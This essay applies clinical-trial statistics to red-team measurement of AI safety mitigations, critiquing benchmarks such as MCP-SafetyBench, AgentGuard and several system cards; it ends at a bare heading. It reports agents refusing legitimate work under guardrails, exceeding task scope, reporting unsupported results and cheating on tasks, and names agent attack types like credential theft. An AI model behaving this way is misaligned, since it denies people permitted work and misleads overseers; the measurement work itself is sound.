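If a treatment reduces every patient's risk by the same proportion, risk falls by more percentage points in patients with a higher baseline risk. Selby and colleagues call this "risk magnification". The same arithmetic applies to AI systems, whose baseline rates of harmful responses vary widely between kinds of harm.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports these rates for eight openly available models, each given 24 plainly worded harmful prompts from each of eleven hazard categories. The share of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. The next table adds a hypothetical mitigation that halves every rate.

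| Hazard | Measured baseline | After a hypothetical halving | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 0.78% | 0.8 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 1.83% | 1.8 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 7.03% | 7.0 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 10.16% | 10.2 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 5.54% | 5.5 |

Measured in percentage points, the mitigation is about thirteen times as effective for sexual content as for violent crimes. The spread of effects (T) across the eleven hazards is 3.0 points, even though the ratio is the same for every hazard. A pooled estimate in points would also be impossible for violent crimes, because a fall of 5.5 points from 1.56% would take the rate below zero. A pooled ratio would predict all eleven effects correctly.

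The lowest baselines are uncertain. With 24 prompts and eight models, each hazard has 192 responses, so 1.56% corresponds to three unsafe ones. If the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 4.5%, and halving the rate could remove from 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because all eight models answered the same 24 prompts. Maple and colleagues also warn that errors by the automated judge make the absolute rates imprecise.

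Predictions also depend on which ratio stays constant across baselines. Medical trials with yes-or-no outcomes often report odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At a baseline of 1.56%, halving the odds and halving the risk both give about 0.8%. At a baseline of 80%, halving the risk gives 40% but halving the odds gives 67%. A team testing a model on which most attacks succeed would therefore get very different predictions from the two ratios.

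### Baseline risk as the only moderator

Medical statisticians use baseline risk to avoid estimating a separate interaction for every patient characteristic. In this method, called risk modelling, they first combine characteristics such as age and blood pressure into a single predicted risk without treatment, then estimate how the treatment effect changes with that risk. In the alternative, effect modelling, they estimate separately how the treatment effect changes with each characteristic.

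Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials*, compared the two models in simulated trials of 500, 2,000 and 5,000 patients with six characteristics. They varied how common the outcome was, how the benefit changed with baseline risk, and whether each characteristic affected the risk, the treatment effect or both. To keep the comparison fair, they generated most of the data from formulas that matched neither model exactly. They also used a standard penalty, the LASSO, to stop the effect model from fitting noise.

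With 500 patients, risk modelling was more accurate than effect modelling in most scenarios and equally accurate in the rest. With 2,000, it was still more accurate in most scenarios. With 5,000, effect modelling was more accurate in about half of the scenarios and risk modelling in about a quarter. Philipona and colleagues conclude that risk modelling may be preferable in small samples. The typical errors below, in percentage points, come from two of their scenarios.

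| Patients | All six characteristics affect both risk and effect: risk model | Same: effect model | One characteristic affects only the effect: risk model | Same: effect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

In the second scenario, one characteristic changes how well the treatment works without changing the baseline risk. The risk model cannot detect this effect, so its error stays at 7 points when the trial grows from 2,000 patients to 5,000. Philipona and colleagues think such characteristics are very rare in medicine. They did not compare either model with the plain average, so the results don't show that a trial of 500 patients should be used to predict individual effects.

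Evidence from published trials also favours risk models. In the review by Selby and colleagues, 87% of risk models met the criteria for credibility, compared with 32% of effect models. This difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because models are more likely to meet the criteria if they test few interactions and choose them on prior evidence, and Selby and colleagues acknowledge that risk models could be expected to do well on both.

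### Using one ratio in a red-team test

None of these medical studies tested AI systems, but a red-team could borrow the simplest version of risk modelling. It would measure each category's attack success rate without the mitigation, estimate a single ratio from all the data, and predict

fall in category = baseline rate × (1 − ratio)

In the earlier example with fraud, self-harm and hacking, the mitigation lowers the overall rate from 32% to 22%, a ratio of 0.69. Applying this ratio to each category's baseline gives predicted falls of 12.5 points for fraud, 6.3 for self-harm and 9.4 for hacking, while the true falls are 14, 8 and 3. With 300 responses, the mean squared error over the target mix is about 40 for the ratio method, compared with 44 for the average in points and 74 for separate category estimates. The ratio method improves only slightly on the average because the baselines differ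 only by a factor of two and the true ratio varies widely between categories. If the team already knew the baselines accurately from earlier tests of the same model, the errors would be about 22 for the ratio method, 30 for the average in points and 33 for separate category estimates.

Simulations in *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials* (Rekkas, Rijnbeek and colleagues, 2023) show how much error can result from wrongly assuming a constant odds ratio. With 4,250 patients and a truly constant ratio, a model with a single ratio had a typical error of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a model that let the ratio change with baseline risk. When the ratio changed steadily with risk, the single-ratio model's error rose to 2.7 points, while the flexible model's was 1.5. In a scenario with a strongly curved relationship, the errors were 5.7 and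 2.0. The relative benefit of real treatments can rise or fall with baseline risk. The paper cites evidence that the diabetes drug metformin has a larger relative benefit for prediabetic patients at higher risk, while vitamin A has a larger relative benefit for infants at lower risk of a lung disease.

Judging errors can also make a constant ratio appear to vary across categories. Suppose a mitigation halves every rate, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A true fall from 20% to 10% would be measured as 19.6% to 10.8%, a ratio of 0.55. A true fall from 1% to 0.5% would be measured as 2.9% to 2.4%, a ratio of about 0.85. The mitigation would seem much weaker in the low-risk category because most of the flagged responses there are false alarms.

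Characteristics that change the effect without changing the baseline may also be more common in AI than in medicine. For example, a filter trained to catch biology requests will reduce harmful answers about biology and do little about fraud, whatever the two baseline rates are. A single ratio for both categories would underestimate the benefit for biology and overestimate it for fraud.

A single ratio is most dangerous when a mitigation backfires in one category, because a team using it can only predict that every rate will fall or that every rate will rise. In the earlier case where the mitigation raises the success rate of hacking prompts from 30% to 40%, the overall ratio is 0.77, so the team would predict a fall to 23%.

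## A worked example: 400 responses across ten harm categories

A team that doesn't trust a single ratio can work in percentage points instead, but must again choose between the average and a separate estimate for each category. This example uses invented numbers to calculate how large the test must be before separate estimates predict better than the average.

Suppose the team writes 400 different prompts, 40 for each of ten harm categories, and gives each category equal weight. In each category, it randomly picks 20 prompts to send to the system without the mitigation and sends the other 20 to the system with it. Each version answers n = 200 prompts. The attack success rate is 30% without the mitigation and 15% with it, so the average effect is 15 percentage points.

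### How precise the two estimates are

Adding the variances, p(1 − p), for the two versions gives

V = 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.3375

The standard error of the average effect is √(V/200), or 4.1 points. A single category has 20 prompts per version, so the standard error of its effect is √(V/20), or 13.0 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect of 15 points runs from about 7 to 23 points. For a category with the same measured effect, it would run from about −10 to 40.

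These intervals treat the estimates as normally distributed, which is only roughly right with 20 prompts. A typical category has six successful attacks without the mitigation and three with it, and one more or one fewer success moves the estimate by 5 points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package for small AI tests that does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. Categories of 20 prompts meet that minimum, but if the team had split its 200 prompts into 14 categories, most categories would not. Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals (which resample the observed results) for fewer than 100 items, because they were too narrow almost everywhere in simulations.

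Using the same V for every category is another approximation. The standard error is 8.3 points for a category whose success rate falls from 10% to 5%, and 14.8 points for one whose rate falls from 50% to 25%. The approximation matters for individual categories but hardly changes the overall comparison. If the success rates in each version vary across categories with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average V is 0.3175 instead of 0.3375.

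### The break-even formula

A category's own estimate is unbiased, so its mean squared error is equal to its variance. With K categories of equal size, each has n/K prompts per version, and the variance is V divided by n/K:

error of separate estimates = KV/n

The average uses all n prompts, so its variance is only V/n. But it also misses each category's true effect by the distance between that effect and the average. The mean of these squared distances over all the categories is T², because T is the standard deviation of the true effects. So

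error of the average = V/n + T²

The average is the better predictor if V/n + T² is less than KV/n. Subtracting V/n from both sides gives

T² < (K − 1)V/n

Here the right-hand side is 9 × 0.3375/200 = 0.0152, and its square root is 0.123. The average therefore predicts the ten category effects better than the category-specific estimates do, unless T is above 12.3 points, about four-fifths of the average effect.

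Tipton and Mamakos's formula for schools leads to the same rule. Ten categories count as nine moderators, so the factor 1 + p is 10. Their formula also includes variation that the moderators don't explain, which here means differences between prompts in the same category. That variation adds the same amount to both errors, so it drops out of the comparison.

Solving for n gives the break-even sample size, in prompts per version:

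n = (K − 1)V/T²

The table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) of the average at 200 prompts per version. The typical error of separate estimates is 13.0 points in every row.

| Spread of effects, T (points) | Typical error of the average (points) | Break-even prompts per version | The same, per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 1,215 | 122 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 475 | 47 |
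| 10 | 10.8 | 304 | 30 |
| 12 | 12.7 | 211 | 21 |
| 15 | 15.6 | 135 | 14 |

At T = 8 the team would need 475 prompts per version, or 950 responses in total, before separate estimates became as accurate as the average. Halving the spread quadruples this break-even sample size, and at T = 5 the team would need 1,215 prompts per version.

The number of prompts needed in each category depends very little on the number of categories. Dividing the formula by K gives (1 − 1/K)V/T². At T = 8, each version needs 26 prompts per category with two categories, 47 with ten and 52 with a hundred. A team that doubles its list of categories from ten to twenty therefore needs slightly more than twice as many prompts in total.

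A spread of 8 points is fairly large for an average effect of 15. If the mitigation halved every category's success rate, T would be half the standard deviation of the baselines, so a T of 8 would require baselines with a standard deviation of 16 points around their mean of 30%. In the earlier example with fraud, self-harm and hacking, T was about 4.4.

### Categories that seem to get worse

Suppose T is 8 points and the true category effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 15 points. Zero is then 15/8, or about 1.9, standard deviations below the mean, so the mitigation truly makes about 3% of categories worse.

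With sampling noise added, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(8² + 13.0²), or 15.3 points, so zero is only about one standard deviation below their mean. About 16% of categories would therefore appear to get worse. In a test of ten categories, that is 1.6 apparent backfires on average, compared with 0.3 real ones.

Only about one in nine categories with a negative estimate would be ones the mitigation really makes worse. The test would also miss many of the categories that do get worse, because each has only about a 59% chance of a negative estimate. A team that switched the mitigation off wherever the estimate was negative would usually remove protection that works.

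These percentages come from the normal approximation, but with 20 prompts per version, each estimate is a multiple of 5 percentage points and some are exactly zero. About 13% of categories would show more successful attacks with the mitigation than without it, and another 8% would show a tie.

The team might decide to act only on statistically significant results. If a category's true effect is 15 points, its estimate has to exceed about 25.5 points to be significant at the 5% level, which happens in about 21% of tests. Those significant estimates average about 33 points, more than twice the true effect.

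Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error and a significant result with the wrong sign a Type S (sign) error. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below about 10%. If the true effect were 15 points, fewer than 1% of significant results would have the wrong sign. If it were 3 points, about a quarter would, and the significant estimates would then be about ten times too large.

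Gelman and Carlin apply the idea to a survey of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter first. Research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well below 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a survey of that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and be eight times too large on average.

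A later reply, *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argues that these measures are less useful for designing and interpreting studies than their users believe. It recommends instead testing against the smallest effect that matters and reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be significant. In the red-team example that is the 25.5 points, which the team can calculate without guessing the true effect. Gelman and Carlin's figures require such a guess, which they say should come from outside the study. But the team can't work out from the critical effect size alone how often a significant estimate will be misleading.

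### Picking the best-looking category

Suppose the mitigation lowers the success rate by 15 points in all ten categories. The ten estimates will still differ by chance. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 20 points when the standard error is 13.0 points. The best-looking category would on average show a fall of about 35 points, which is more than the 30% success rate without the mitigation. The worst-looking category would on average seem to get 5 points worse.

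If the true effects do vary, the mitigation tends to work better than usual in the category with the highest estimate. At T = 8, though, that estimate averages about 38 points and the true effect in the category averages about 21, so the team would overstate the effect by about 17 points.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, calculate its size for a choice among three options. If the options are equally good, the true value of the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard errors on average. If their true values are one standard error apart, the average shortfall is still 0.54 standard errors, not the 0.22 given in the original paper.

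The same bias arises when a team makes many small choices instead of one. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) describes a decision-maker who picks the better-looking of two options in each of several groups and then adds up the expected payoffs. The total will be too high, even if each choice was the best one available.

In the red-team example, the team can switch the mitigation on or leave it off in each category. Suppose T is 8 and the team switches it on only where the estimate is positive. If it counts the other categories as zero, it will estimate an average benefit of 16.3 points across the ten categories, but the true benefit will be about 13.6. Switching the mitigation on everywhere would have given 15, so the team overestimates the benefit and also makes poor choices.

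The team can correct the forecast by running 20 new prompts per version in the category that looked best. The new estimate will be unbiased, because the team did not use it to choose the category, but it will still have a standard error of 13 points.

### Sending the same prompts to both versions

The team could instead write 200 prompts and send each one to both versions, which still produces 400 responses. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of a difference between paired scores. For one prompt, it is

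V = s₀² + s₁² − 2r s₀s₁

where s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of the outcomes without and with the mitigation, and r is the correlation between the two outcomes on the same prompt. If r is 0.5, V is 0.3375 − √(0.21 × 0.1275), or about 0.174, roughly half of its earlier value. (Miller's own example with a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances reports a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half.)

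With 200 prompts, a correlation of 0.5 means roughly the following results:

| | Fails with mitigation | Succeeds with mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without mitigation | 35 | 25 |
| Fails without mitigation | 135 | 5 |

The estimated effect is (35 − 5)/200, or 15 percentage points. The other 160 prompts have the same result in both versions, so they add nothing to the difference.

Pairing lowers the standard error to 2.9 points for the average and 9.3 for a single category. Because the estimates are less noisy, the value of T above which separate estimates predict better than the average also falls, from 12.3 to 8.8 points. At T = 8 the average still predicts slightly better, with a typical error of 8.5 points compared with 9.3. The break-even sample size falls from 475 to about 245 prompts. About 11% of categories would appear to get worse, down from 16%. If all ten effects were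 identical, the highest estimate would be about 14 points too high instead of 20.

The team can calculate r from its results but has to guess it when planning the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of one model's own scores. If both models' scores have the same variance, this implies a correlation of about 0.5. All the data came from tests of whether answers were correct, so the correlation for harmful responses might be different.

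With success rates of 30% and 15%, r can be at most 0.64, which happens if every prompt that succeeds with the mitigation also succeeds without it. The threshold for T is then 7.6 points. If r is 0.2, the threshold is 11.1 points. The correlation has to be measured within categories because some categories may be easier to attack both with and without the mitigation. That would raise the correlation across the whole test without making any category's estimate more precise.

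*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports a similar pattern in comparisons of language classifiers. The estimated difference between two models is more likely to be exaggerated or have the wrong sign when the test set is smaller, the true difference is smaller, or the models agree on fewer items.

### Repeating prompts or writing new ones

The team could also run each prompt several times. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions are in the test and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers. Repeated runs reduce only the second part. For m paired prompts, each run R times in both versions, the squared standard error of a category effect is

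(variance between prompts + run-to-run variance/R)/m

Suppose 0.054 of the paired V of 0.174 comes from real differences between prompts in the same category, and the other 0.120 comes from randomness in the answers. The true effect then varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 23 points.

| Prompts per category | Runs of each prompt per version | Total responses | Standard error of a category effect (points) |
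|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 400 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 5 | 2,000 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 2,000 | 4.2 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.2 |

Running 20 prompts an unlimited number of times would measure the average effect on those 20 exactly, but the standard error for the category would still be 5.2 points, because another 20 prompts from the same category would have a different average effect. Running 100 prompts once each would give a smaller standard error.

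*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different statistic. If the total number of responses is fixed and new prompts require no extra resources, one response per prompt gives the smallest variance.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested this kind of trade-off on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking every question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same budget first for new questions and then for different wordings of the instructions.

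Repeated runs are more useful when the team can't get more prompts, for instance because experts have to write them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that random variation in a model's answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two models had a standard error of about 4 points with pairing alone, and averaging over many runs reduced it to 1 or 2.

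Miller advises against instead making the model less random by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much its word choices vary. This changes the behaviour under test, and it can turn noise that repeated runs would remove into differences between questions, which remain however many times the test is run. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature triples the smallest variance that the test can reach.

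New prompts also have to differ from the old ones. If a team writes five near-identical versions of each of four hacking prompts, the 20 prompts may give little more information than four would. In the unpaired test, the standard error for hacking would then be up to 29 points instead of 13. Miller shows that this problem can be large in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once the calculation accounted for this grouping.

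The choice of judge adds error too. When Messing had three AI judges score 141 responses from a safety benchmark, differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for about 44% of the variance in the estimated safety rate. Some of this error should cancel when the same judge scores both versions of a system, if its error rates are the same for both.

### What the break-even rule assumes

The rule compares squared errors averaged over all the categories. In the original unpaired test, the average predicts a single category's effect better if the true effect is within 12.3 points of the average. At T = 8, about one category in eight lies outside that range. Half of those have effects below 2.7 points, including every category in which the mitigation backfires. The average can therefore predict better overall but worse in the categories that a safety team most needs to know about.

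Squared error also penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. Predicting 15 points for a category whose true effect is 5 counts the same as predicting 15 for one whose true effect is 25, although only the first mistake leaves users less protected than the team believes. And the rule weights every category equally, so an error about spam counts as much as an error of the same size about biological weapons.

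Finally, the rule depends on T, which the team doesn't know. The ten unpaired estimates would have a standard deviation of about 13 points if the true effects were identical, 15 if T were 8, and 18 if T were at the threshold of 12.3. But with only ten categories, that standard deviation varies by 3 or 4 points from one test to the next, so the results can't reliably show whether T is above the threshold.

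## Published tests of safety prompts, guardrails and model safeguards

A published evaluation can report thousands of results and still have only a handful of tests in each category. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with outside tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to such tools. Zong and colleagues wrote 245 tests, each combining an ordinary task with one attack, and ran them on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They also tried putting a safety prompt before the user's request, instructing the model to stop if, for example, a command could delete files or expose a password.

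### One safety prompt, 13 models

Across all models and tests, the safety prompt lowered the attack success rate from 39.88% (1,270 of 3,185 attacks) to 38.65% (1,231). The published p-value of 0.29 implies a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.6 points to a rise of 1.2.

Zong and colleagues report that seven models improved, by 0.81 points (GPT-4o) to 8.98 points (o4-mini), and six got worse, by 0.01 points (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 5.30 points (Kimi K2). With 245 tests, one changed result moves a model's rate by 0.41 points. GPT-4o's improvement therefore amounts to two tests and Kimi K2's decline to 13. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's change is smaller than one test, so it can only be a rounding difference.

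At a success rate of 40%, the standard error of one model's change is about 4.4 points if its results with and without the prompt are independent, and 3.1 points if their correlation is 0.5. The standard deviation of the 13 changes, which also follows from the p-value, is about 4.0 points, and chance could produce most of that variation. The fall for o4-mini is 2.0 to 2.8 standard errors from zero, but it is the largest of the 13 changes. If the prompt had no effect on any model, at least one would change that much in 6% to 45% of such experiments, depending on the correlation.

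Seven of the nine proprietary models improved and none of the four open-source models did, a pattern that is harder to attribute to chance. If the two kinds of model responded alike, a split this extreme would occur about 2% of the time. However, 13 models can be divided into two groups in many ways, and some of these could show a split like this by chance. Also, neither of the two Anthropic models improved, although both are proprietary.

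### Twenty attack types, two of them with a single test

A reader can work out the number of tests for each attack type from the published success rates, because ten tests, for example, can only give multiples of 10%. The largest type has 31 tests, 11 of the 20 types have ten or fewer, and two have only one. The table shows the six types for which Zong and colleagues discuss the prompt's effect, with counts derived from the published percentages.

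| Attack type | Tests | Successful attacks without prompt | Successful attacks with prompt | Change (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code execution | 10 | 34 of 130 | 6 of 130 | −21.5 | 0.0016 |
| Credential theft | 9 | 49 of 117 | 24 of 117 | −21.4 | 0.0027 |
| Remote access | 10 | 17 of 130 | 3 of 130 | −10.8 | 0.0093 |
| Preference manipulation | 22 | 136 of 286 | 157 of 286 | +7.3 | below 0.05 |
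| Function overlapping | 23 | 150 of 299 | 178 of 299 | +9.4 | below 0.05 |
| Privilege misuse | 1 | 8 of 13 | 11 of 13 | +23.1 | 0.082 |
| All 20 types | 245 | 1,270 of 3,185 | 1,231 of 3,185 | −1.2 | 0.29 |

The largest apparent harm, a 23.1-point rise for privilege misuse, comes from one test on which three of the 13 models went from resisting the attack to failing. The p-value of 0.082 matches a t-test on the 13 differences, ten of which are zero. A sign test is better suited to so few changes, and with all three in the same direction it gives a p-value of 0.25.

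Even a p-value well below 0.05 would be little evidence about privilege misuse in general. These p-values treat the models as the sample and the tests as fixed, so they indicate whether other models would respond in the same way to the same tests. To predict the effect on new attacks of the same type, a team needs a sample of attacks, and adding models doesn't enlarge that sample. The statistically significant results have the same problem. Without the prompt, no model failed more than three of the ten remote-access tests, so the same three tests could account for all 17 successful attacks.

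Zong and colleagues conclude that developers need targeted defences instead of a universal safety prompt. Their data give some support to the idea that the prompt's effect varies. Attack success fell by 17.8 points over the 29 tests of code execution, credential theft and remote access. It rose by 8.4 points over the 45 tests of preference manipulation and function overlapping, which both steer the model towards the wrong tool. If the prompt's effect, averaged over the models, varies between tests of the same type with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 26-point gap between the two groups is more than five standard errors from zero. With a standard deviation of 40 points, it is still almost three. Comparing groups chosen after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence, but the prompt's wording gives a separate reason to expect the difference, because it explicitly warns about passwords,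 credentials and suspicious commands.

The evidence for individual attack types is weaker. With 20 types, the strict Bonferroni correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below 0.0025, and only the published value for malicious code execution meets it. A team that ran the same 245 tests on one model would also get far noisier estimates for each type than the 13 models give together. By the break-even formula, the average would predict that model's 20 effects better than the separate estimates would, unless T was above about 14 to 19 points. The published changes suggest a T of about 7 points if the prompt affects the other 14 types equally, although effects on a single model may vary more than averages over 13 models.

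So the results support a broad distinction between openly malicious actions and misleading tools, but not 20 separate estimates. They also don't show that a targeted defence would work better, because Zong and colleagues didn't test one. A team can't simply switch the prompt on for credential theft and off for function overlapping, because attackers don't say which type of attack they are using.

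The small average also reflects the benchmark's mix of attacks. The three types with the largest reductions make up only 12% of the tests. If they made up half of the attacks on a real system, and the other types kept their relative shares, the same results would give an average reduction of 8.4 points instead of 1.2.

### Guardrails for a coding agent

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, tested a larger intervention on a single system, the language model agent Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave the agent 15 guardrails, written rules about what to avoid and what to do instead, which they derived from 461 recorded failures on 282 programming tasks. They tested the agent on 100 other tasks, running each three times with the guardrails and three times without. Each task contained one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file.

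The guardrails reduced the share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as exceeding the task's scope or reporting unsupported results, from 69.0% to 26.7%, a fall of 42.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 33.0 to 51.7). They also made the agent refuse or abandon legitimate work in 58 of 300 runs, which reviewers never saw in runs without guardrails.

Three reviewers then judged what the guardrails had done in each of the 300 guarded runs:

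| Effect of the guardrails | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safety gain, no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Safety gain, some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, no change in safety | 25 |
| Safety loss | 6 |
| Safety loss and legitimate work lost | 1 |

The first two rows add up to the paper's 129 safety gains, and the last three add up to its 32 adverse effects. Most of the adverse effects are unfinished work, and only seven runs became less safe. The 32 exclude 29 runs in which safety improved but legitimate work suffered, so the guardrails did some harm in 61 runs.

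Dai and Wang sort the guardrails into five groups and count effects for each. The group for artifacts and reporting had 29 adverse effects, and the one for understanding tasks and resolving file paths had 27. These counts add up to more than 32 because one run can activate several groups, and each activation counts separately. The group for running commands and recovering from errors had the largest number of beneficial effects (120), but the agent also activated it most often.

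Dai and Wang suggest focusing future improvements on the two groups with the most adverse effects. This is a reasonable way to look for faults, but comparing the groups' risks also requires the number of activations in each. The reporting group's 29 adverse effects would be a rate of about 10% if it had 300 activations and 29% if it had 100. The difference between the two groups' counts, 29 and 27, is not meaningful in either case. With 300 activations each, their rates would differ by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of at least 2.4 points.

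### What three runs of the same task add

Like repeated runs of one prompt, three runs of one task are not independent tests. Without the guardrails, the agent behaved abnormally in 207 runs, all of them on 74 tasks. This was 93% of its runs on those tasks, and it never behaved abnormally on the other 26.

Dai and Wang account for this by resampling whole tasks when they calculate confidence intervals. Comparing the resulting standard errors with those for 300 independent runs shows how much information the test lost through repetition.

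| Outcome | Without guardrails | With guardrails | Standard error if runs were independent (points) | Standard error from published interval (points) | Equivalent number of independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% | 3.7 | 4.8 | 180 |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% | 4.1 | 5.1 | 190 |
| Legitimate work refused | 0% | 19.3% | 2.3 | 3.6 | 120 |
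| Whole task successful | 21.7% | 35.0% | 3.6 | 4.2 | 230 |

Needless refusals were the most consistent across repeated runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks three times each took 300 runs, but measured the rate of needless refusals only about as precisely as running 120 different tasks once each would have.

Most of the 32 adverse effects involve lost work, so they probably cluster much as the refusals do. They amount to 10.7% of the runs, with a 95% confidence interval that would be 7% to 14% if the runs were independent, but 5% to 16% with the same clustering as the refusals. As few as 11 tasks could have produced all 32 effects. Separate estimates for the five groups of guardrails, let alone the 15 individual rules, would each be based on very few different tasks.

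The seven safety losses may reflect chance rather than harm. On the 74 tasks where the unguarded agent sometimes behaved abnormally, 15 of its runs were clean. Given this variation, if a second set of 300 unguarded runs were matched against the first, a clean run would be expected to be paired with an abnormal one in 8 to 15 cases. Reviewers who looked for a cause in the record of each run could rule out some of these chance differences, but comparing unguarded runs with each other would show how many they missed.

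The three reviewers agreed closely (Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 for the effects). But they could see which runs had guardrails, so a shared expectation could have biased their ratings without lowering their agreement. All the tasks used the same software project and included a deliberate problem, so the 19.3% refusal rate does not predict how often the agent would refuse legitimate work in everyday use.

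### Harm categories in system cards

Developers publish the results of their own safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The cards divide results in several ways at once, and each further division leaves fewer prompts per result. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) sorts dangerous capabilities into biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has separate sections for users under 18, images, mental health and attempts to get round safeguards over several messages.

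Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, by type of harm. In single-message tests, Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. The two models had similar results on child safety and mental health. Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower on election integrity, but the difference was "within the margin of error".

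The card's summary describes these changes in words, without counts, and mentions a margin of error only for elections. Readers need counts and margins of error to judge the other changes. For example, if the share of harmless conversations in one category fell from 95% to 90%, with 50 conversations per model, the fall would be about one standard error. A fall of that size would be statistically significant only with about 210 or more conversations per model.

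Overall rates also need large samples when nearly all responses are harmless. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an overall harmless response rate of 97.84% on requests that violate Anthropic's policies, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. If the prompts are independent, a difference of that size is significant at the 5% level when each model answers about 570 of them. Finding the same difference within one category would take about 570 prompts in that category. Anthropic also changed the categories between cards, adding one for illegal substances, separating self-harm from disordered eating, and merging two categories of child sexual abuse, so results for one category may not measure the same thing in every card.

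Anthropic reports that its test of political even-handedness for Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. If 95% of the pairs met the standard, the standard error would be 0.6 percentage points for independent pairs. It could be as high as 1.8 points if every pair on a topic had the same result, because the test would then contain only 150 independent observations.

Comparisons between successive models don't isolate the effect of a mitigation, since the models also differ in their general training. Anthropic comes closer to isolating one in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September. Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the safety instructions it adds on its website, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A team would need results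 with and without those instructions on the same prompts to estimate their effect for each category.

In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs in ordinary use will not violate the harassment policy, even without other safeguards. That is about one violation in 2,100 outputs. With a simple random sample, OpenAI would need about 47,000 outputs to estimate this rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, and about 470 million to reduce the standard error to 0.0001 points, the figure's last decimal place. OpenAI extrapolated from conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, so the estimate assumes that people will use the new model in the same way.

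### Results from outside testers

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports separate results for each risk, including the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, about 140 per model would be enough to make the difference between the two models on chemical weapons statistically significant, but Gemini's difference between chemical and biological weapons would require about 17,000 attempts in each category. Readers can therefore sometimes use a table of these rates to tell which model is safer, but not which category is weaker.

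Gray Swan also measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. As an estimate for new scenarios, that figure could have a standard error as high as 5.4 points if the agent always cheated in some scenarios and never in others.

Even a precise result for a whole category can hide a failure within it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's model before its release in November. An early version rarely refused requests on one of SecureBio's biology benchmarks when the separate biological classifiers were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on that benchmark. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem.

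## Hierarchical models that combine category and average estimates

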